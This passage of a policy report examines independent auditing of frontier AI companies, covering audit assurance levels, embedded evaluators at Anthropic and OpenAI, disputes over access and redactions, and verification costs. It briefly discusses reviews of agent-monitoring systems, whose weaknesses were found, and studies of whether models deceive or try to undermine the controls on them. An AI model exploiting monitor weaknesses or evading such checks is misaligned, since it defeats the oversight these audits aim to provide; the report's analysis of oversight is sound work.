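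|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | One system and the decisions about it | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Achievable now |
| AAL-2: moderate | One or more systems, and wider company practice | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
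| AAL-3: high | All the company's activities | White-box access to every model; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | All activities, including deliberate deception | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Continuous | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

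An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. It cannot detect a training run that the company has hidden. A company with a hidden run is about as likely to pass as one without, so a pass should not change a sceptic's opinion about whether a hidden run exists.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. AISI could not confirm this for GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Auditors at this level should be able to catch negligence and selective reporting of favourable test results, but may miss something a company deliberately conceals outside the sampled areas. An AAL-3 audit would detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but the authors accept that a very sceptical observer would still not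 rely on it when the stakes were extremely high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, and suggest it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and early trials of the higher levels. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

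The authors acknowledge that some professions would not regard an AAL-1 engagement as an audit, because it relies so heavily on what the company says. They make two general recommendations about which level should apply to which developer, but otherwise leave the question open. An audit at any level can become outdated within days or weeks if the company changes its system, so they want each report to list the assumptions that must remain true for its conclusions to hold. Some of the authors work for organisations that could sell such audits, including Apollo and Transluce.

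A single level may also combine scope, access and duration, which do not always match. METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI lasted three weeks, which suggests AAL-1, but they saw internal code and spoke to staff, which resembles AAL-2. They also examined the monitoring system rather than the whole company. Audit reports would probably be more informative if they stated scope, access and duration separately and gave a level only when all three met it.

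The level describes how confident the auditor is, and an AAL-3 auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. Readers could easily mistake a high level for a good result, so a company might advertise its level and say little about the findings, much as HireVue advertised its audit.

### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose are narrower because they test a company only against its own safety framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

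Choosing a reviewer is difficult because few organisations have all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of checking compliance and handling secrets but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo understand the models but had never conducted a compliance review when the paper appeared. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining them, though they warn that shared responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake. They outline three versions of the review:

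| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Adds internal reports, system documentation and staff interviews | Adds evidence of daily operations and technical systems |
| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific checks | A full list of specific checks |
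| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist audit is cheap and exposes almost nothing, but it should hardly change a sceptic's opinion. The reviewer sees little that an outsider could not find, checks the company against commitments that may be too vague to break, and cannot tell the public who passed. The audit might still be useful as a rehearsal, since the company would learn which of its promises are too unclear to check.

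Most of the gain in credibility probably comes from the next step, in which a reviewer reads internal reports and interviews staff. The reviewer can then compare what the company wrote with what it did, and a list of specific checks makes it harder to excuse a failure. For example, if a company promises "appropriate review" in its framework before a release, the list might require a named official to sign the test results at least a day before the release decision. Such a review can settle many claims about procedure without giving outsiders access to the model's weights.

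A reviewer can truthfully report that the official signed on time without establishing that the test results were correct. The test could also have been so weak that any model would have passed. A comprehensive audit reduces this problem by adding technical evidence.

### The case for limited access

Developers have some good reasons to give auditors less than full access. The Frontier Model Forum says that third-party assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems and development processes in depth. The forum considers outside assessments most valuable when a model is near a dangerous level of capability, when its safeguards are new, or when the developer lacks expertise because the subject is highly specialised or secret.

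This is a good argument for letting the developer do most of the testing, but a weak one for accepting its conclusions unchecked, because sceptics mainly doubt whether the people who know the system best will report on it accurately. An auditor who repeats a sample of the developer's tests, as at AAL-2, can use the developer's expertise and still check its conclusions.

Another argument is that outputs are better evidence than internals, but this is true only for some questions. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from its decisions alone, and reading the code would add little. But outputs may reveal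 nothing about a model's hidden abilities, how a training run was conducted or how secure the weights are.

OpenAI takes a more moderate position. When it signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, it said that each would receive access based on what its evaluation needed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is sensible in principle, because someone checking whether a committee met does not need the weights. Brundage and colleagues also want access to be proportional to the risk and to the level of assurance the audit is meant to provide.

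The principle becomes much weaker if the developer alone decides what an evaluation needs. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that, within weeks, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was withholding access it had promised. OpenAI replied that he had misrepresented its plans and that Apollo could ask for more access.

Developers also fear that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. Casper and colleagues answer that rivals already recruit one another's researchers, who may take more know-how with them than any auditor would. This is a fair reply about know-how, but it doesn't cover weights, since a single copied file could give a thief the whole model. The case for limiting access is therefore strongest when auditors want to copy the weights, and much weaker when they want to run tests on the developer's own machines.

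Some requests and some refusals will still be unreasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose that an independent mediator settle these disputes quickly so that they don't delay the audit. If a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. The auditor would then report that the claim remains unverified by the developer's choice.

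## What happened when AI companies let evaluators inside?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer some of this deeper access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Before then, evaluators mostly tested models from outside the company or commented on what it had written about itself.

### Before anyone moved in

OpenAI's earlier terms show how much control a developer could keep. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered every evaluator payment that did not depend on the results, though some declined. The contract excerpts it released treated both the evaluator's work and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information, so an evaluator who signed could not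 freely tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

METR started by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe. For a pilot review in 2025, METR noted that the public version of the report already contained much of the evidence, including test results and observations of how released models behaved. In March 2026, METR described a more practical exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

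In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger that AI could speed up its own development by automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was little evidence of the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially at an earlier stage. A reviewer can find faults like these without working inside the company, provided the company shares its reasoning and lets the reviewer publish.

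Later that month METR released its Frontier Risk Report, which Apollo Research cites to support its argument that a company's controls can matter as much as its models.

### A summer at OpenAI

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research were able to check such controls in a three-week pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They wrote a 61-page internal report but published only a short summary. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the weaknesses they found, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. As with GPT-5.5's final safeguards, the public has good evidence that there were weaknesses but must rely on the company's claim that it fixed them.

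Publishing only a short summary is defensible because the full report could help someone evade the monitoring. OpenAI could still let the evaluators return and publish one more sentence on whether the fixes worked.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer was more hurried. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered markedly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

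The investigators still produced the best independent account of the attack, including the number of agents that took part. But six days of access is a poor basis for ruling anything out. If an AI agent misses a message in a huge archive and nobody has time to read the archive again, the message will seem not to exist. OpenAI also edited the investigation, so readers have to allow for what the company removed as well as what the investigators had no time to find.

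### September's promises and the dispute over publication

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to do the same, and spoke of giving evaluators "employee-like access". Neither promise settled who would control the evaluators' reports.

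In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A second Reuters story, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, explained that this was hard to resolve because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For instance, the amount of computing power behind a new model would interest a competitor, but it also helps an evaluator work out why the company's models are improving.

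METR published its own proposals on 14 October, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible, and the company announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Under the agreement, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

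Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers who see such an objection know to be cautious about the surrounding conclusion. These terms are a large improvement on ones that keep even the contract secret.

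Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It expects them to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company.

METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

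- Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still make redactions, which they can publicly challenge.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will decide whether to expand its access and rights. Anthropic's work with Faculty, the AI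 business of Accenture, is also at an early stage, and Faculty has more limited rights than METR.

### What METR found

On 5 November METR published two documents based on unusually deep access to Anthropic's records. One estimates how much faster AI is making Anthropic's research. The other reviews the section on automated research in the company's August risk report.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

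METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's older scores had understated its models or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

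Inside access let METR use evidence that an outsider would lack. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included data on unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also considered informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and faster individuals do not make a whole company proportionally faster.

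METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) bears more directly on Anthropic's commitments. The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, which had read the private version of the report and much other internal data, thus publicly questioned a judgement that developers usually make alone.

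METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate in May but was more favourable to the company in November. Access can therefore help a developer too, because a favourable review is more credible from an evaluator with a record of harsh reviews than from one that has never objected to anything.

Readers still have little of the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another researcher who saw it might reach a different figure.

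Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He may well be right about some of the details. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost anything that embarrassed it, and only METR can tell readers whether the company redacted more than that reason justified.

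McCandlish also wrote that this assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a much broader power than the October agreement gives it. The heavy redactions are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the newer terms. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a better test of how narrow the new redaction categories are in practice.

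### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave different tasks to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of the earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the company opens | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction | Payment |
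|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | About three weeks | Code and documents on monitoring | Conversations with staff | Short public summary | METR accepts none |
| METR at Anthropic, research-speed assessment | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models | About 15 interviews | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact anything non-public | None; free use of models |
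| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Six people | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Staff encouraged to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | METR accepts none |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Code, training data and model versions, for agreed questions and periods | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence | Computing supplied; fee unclear |
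| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential material | METR accepts none |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | Approved researchers | Transluce controls the text; redactions; nothing on internal-only models | None; computing supplied |
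| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | "Deep access" to models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for internal use; some findings public | Unclear |

Apollo's assessment has the most clearly defined standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, proposed building assessments around developers' safety claims. The developer states a claim, and the evaluator looks for evidence that would verify or falsify it and then reports publicly. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this approach to whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will examine the claims about training, testing, internal use and detection described in the previous section, and will publish one report on training and a second on the other three.

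The advantage of this design is that evaluators can prove OpenAI wrong. If OpenAI claims that its models have never attempted such subversion during internal use, one clear counterexample refutes the claim. An evaluator asked only to "review safety practices" can always find something to praise and something to improve. The drawback is that evaluators may not examine a problem nobody turned into a claim, and a narrow claim is easier to defend. OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to agreed models and periods, so Apollo could truthfully confirm a claim about the spring while something went wrong in the summer. Apollo's reports will need to state the dates prominently.

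METR's main assessment at OpenAI is more open-ended. METR will examine the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi. This gives METR a better chance of finding something that OpenAI did not anticipate, but it also means the assessment has no pass mark. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, whose scope was still under discussion according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

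In a pilot starting in early December, Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough to catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can see the models' unedited written reasoning and can ask for more access as they work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

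Transluce's staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction weakens the case for embedding Transluce at all, because the risk of harm before release is a main reason for working inside a developer. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, the unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The public will read only about released models, and might assume that a reassuring report on them applies to every model OpenAI runs.

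Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than verification. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests some independence of mind. But an outside team that helps build a safeguard is badly placed to certify it later, so OpenAI would do better not to count Goodfire among its independent assessors.

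### Talking to employees

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If someone OpenAI has not selected approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something awkward to the evaluators must therefore expect the company to learn about it.

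Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for the gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines and the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo cannot report the gap, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

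There is a reasonable case for requiring corroboration, since employees can be mistaken and a damaging rumour is hard to retract. But the company under examination can withhold that corroboration. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal reduces this problem only if Apollo can describe the subject specifically enough for readers to see what is missing.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". The messages would also show what staff said to one another before they knew an evaluator was interested.

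OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for turning what they learn informally into official statements. OpenAI still decides on each request. It has some reason to keep Slack closed, because a whole company's messages would include much private and irrelevant material. It has much less reason to withhold the channels in which staff discuss the models and tests that the evaluators are examining.

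OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees earlier in the autumn made these limits look worse. The company cited breaches of its information policies, while two of the three said they were dismissed over their contact with outside evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the dismissals showed the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he sees such disputes mainly from the employees' side.

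Without the internal records, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to discipline people who leak secrets, even when evaluators are present. But an evaluator's contact at the company has to make many small decisions about what the evaluator should see. If the rules are unclear and a mistake could get them fired, they will probably share less. Whatever happened in these cases, OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and protecting anyone who stays within those limits.

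### Can six people cover a company?

Anthropic compared its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models improved.

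METR's assessment of research speed gives a rough idea of what six people can do. Two and a half people spent 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, on one question and its related review. At that rate, six people working on nothing else could examine about 11 such questions a year. Apollo's team will have about 104 person-weeks for its four claims, or 26 for each, if all six work full-time. Both teams are therefore large enough to examine some important claims well, but far too small to vouch for a whole company.

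Anthropic has responded partly by using more organisations. Besides SecureBio and Faculty, it is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has likewise divided its work among four assessors. Extra teams help most with subjects that METR lacks the time or expertise to cover. They help less if each sees only a small area, because they may all miss a failure that spans several areas, such as a dangerous model run on a badly monitored system.

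### Standards, access and consequences

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to a credible check. METR has broad access, can compare Anthropic's risk reports with the company's internal evidence, takes no payment, and can publish without permission. The agreement is weakest on independence, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to continue. The summer review at OpenAI had good access to a narrower subject, but the public received few of its findings and no confirmation of the fixes.

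OpenAI's newer agreements are more uneven. Apollo has a clear standard but limited control over its evidence. METR can investigate freely, but only within one training run. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could discourage evaluators from going easy on a future employer. Goodfire lacks a clear public standard and has little independence from its client.

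These agreements also let outsiders check Altman's pledge that OpenAI would give "employee-like access". Transluce, one of the organisations meant to receive it, says its access is not comparable to that. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, but an employee can also talk freely to colleagues and follow a problem into another team's files. ITPro notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary document that six companies signed in September. The programme may satisfy the accord, but it does not yet match Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls it a first phase, so later phases could still do so.

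Neither company appears to have promised to delay a release or halt a training run if its embedded evaluators report a serious problem. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. This is probably quicker than a public dispute, but the committee's members, who make the final decision, sit on the board of a body that controls OpenAI. In Anthropic's visible response to METR's November findings, McCandlish promised to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety framework, along with new steps on safety and security.

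## How can verification be made affordable?

Verifying all of a frontier developer's safety commitments would take a lot of computing and many more people than the small teams now inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The cost would still be small relative to the largest developers' revenue, but it would be a much heavier burden for smaller companies. There may also be too few qualified evaluators, however much developers are willing to pay.

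### What evaluators spend

METR had about 35 employees in summer 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Miles Brundage co-founded a smaller organization, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to work on auditing standards. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. The $13 million target comes to about $460,000 per person per year.

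Governments fund their AI institutes at very different levels. Britain's AISI receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026.

Private investors are also funding evaluation. Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and doctors, had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Vals has begun to release tests of frontier risks too, but its customers mostly want to know which model to buy, so its growth is weak evidence that anyone would pay as readily for a safety audit.

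### The price of running tests

Evaluators also need computing power, especially to test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Costs range from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands. The cheapest benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents under the same conditions, averages $13 per evaluation. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the project's benchmarks at roughly $800. The table adds figures from *EarlyEval* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

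| What the evaluator runs | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on 102 science tasks | $13 on average | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| One agent on eight benchmarks | $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| One agent on software problems that involve images | Over $2,200 for the costliest model | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent trying to replicate 20 research papers | $9,500 | Hugging Face |
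| One model on 68 unsolved mathematics problems | Up to $20,400, at $300 per problem | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| The same, eight times each | $320,000 | Hugging Face |

These sums are small for a frontier developer but an obstacle for outsiders. Hugging Face argues that money, more than technical ability, now limits academics, journalists and even government institutes. Donors cover some of the gap. For example, Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026.

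Evaluators can't safely save money by cutting each test short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that an agent's score depends heavily on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, it is allowed to use. On AISI's cyber tasks, a leading model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it reached the same rate on tasks that take 14 hours. In one simulated network attack, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens.

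At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, a single attempt costs $25 with the smaller token budget and $500 with the larger. If an auditor tries 100 tasks eight times each, the total is $20,000 with the smaller budget and $400,000 with the larger. The cheaper test might miss the ability the auditor is looking for.

Researchers have found some ways to evaluate models with less computing. Hugging Face reports that the computing for older question-and-answer benchmarks can be cut by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts solved. *EarlyEval* describes a method that predicts early in a run whether the agent will succeed, and reports that it preserved success rates and rankings even for agents not used to build the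 predictor.

These methods are suited to comparing models. But a safety auditor often wants to know whether a model can do something that no earlier model could, and a filter that drops every task with a low success rate removes the tasks that would show this. Auditors could use the shortened tests for routine monitoring and run the hardest tasks in full.

### Six evaluators as a share of revenue

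METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six people. A team of that size would cost $6 million a year, assuming $1 million per person: $500,000 in salary, which is near the top of METR's advertised range, $250,000 for benefits, management, legal help and security, and $250,000 for computing. That is 0.03% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. If computing cost ten times as much, the share would still be only about 0.1%.

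Older forms of auditing cost more in total. The largest technology companies and banks pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, according to their annual proxy statements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in recent years. These safeguards cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, at an average of about €115,000 each.

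AI evaluation will probably cost more per site than nuclear inspection, because AI evaluators often have to invent the test first, while nuclear inspectors measure known materials with methods they have refined for decades. But there are only a few frontier developers, and the IAEA's safeguards budget would pay for at least 25 teams of six.

### Money or people?

For large developers, then, a shortage of qualified people is a bigger constraint than money. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had enough funding but could not find enough researchers, even at the salaries it offers. AISI can pay most staff no more than £145,000, and The Star reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Kahn says that people with the right mix of technical and governance skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

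Extra money can shift the shortage of experts from one organization to another without reducing it. If METR outbids AISI for a biosecurity specialist, METR can do more and AISI less. Higher pay should eventually attract new people, but training an expert takes years.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes him as saying that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Matching every role would make a full audit very demanding, since a frontier developer employs specialists in data, chips, training, security and much else.

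Homewood and colleagues proposed mixed teams of accountants and AI evaluators, and Brundage suggested to Kahn a wider mix that also includes security testers and academics. Mixed teams help because only some of the work requires rare skills. An experienced financial auditor can check whether an official signed a test report on time, which leaves the AI specialist free to judge the test. The team still needs someone who understands both subjects well enough to notice problems that a specialist in either one would miss.

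Verification can be expensive for small developers. The $6 million team would cost 30% of revenue at a company that earns $20 million a year. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost 1.5% to 3%. A much lighter check is probably enough if the company's models are well behind the frontier. But its size is a poor reason to look less closely if it has built something dangerous, and a public subsidy or common fund could pay part of the cost.

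### When does cheating pay?

Because evaluators are scarce, they cannot watch everything. They may not need to if companies expect cheating to cost them more than it earns. A company that cares only about money will comply when:

*audit probability × chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating*

The chance of detection is the chance that an auditor who looks will find the violation. The penalty includes fines, lost customers and delayed releases.

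Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping tests it had promised to run. Auditors examine one release in five and have a 50% chance of discovering the omission in a release they examine. Discovery would cost the company $100 million in fines and lost contracts. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million, so skipping the tests doesn't pay. Auditing slightly more than one release in ten would be enough to make skipping them unprofitable.

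Suppose a company could earn $50 million by releasing a model a month before its safeguards are ready, and the only penalty is a $1 million fine. Even if auditors examine every release and never miss anything, the company still gains $49 million. Hiring more auditors wouldn't change that, so the authorities would need a penalty above $50 million or a remedy that removes the gain, such as an order to withdraw the model until the safeguards work.

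An inaccurate audit also deters cheating poorly because it fails some companies that complied, and deterrence depends on how much cheating raises the chance of failure. A strict check might fail 80% of non-compliant companies and 5% of compliant ones, so cheating raises the chance of failure by 75 percentage points. If a lax check fails 10% of non-compliant companies and 5% of compliant ones, cheating raises it by only five points. If auditors examine one release in five, a penalty of about $33 million is enough for the strict check to deter the company that hopes to save $5 million. With the lax check, the penalty would have to be $500 million, which may be more than the company is worth.

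The condition describes deliberate cheating by a company that weighs the odds. It applies less well to carelessness, or to a manager who will collect a bonus for an early launch and leave before anyone fines the company. It also assumes somebody will impose the penalty. New York City's fines for missing bias audits looked substantial, but the city rarely imposed them.

### Checking a sample

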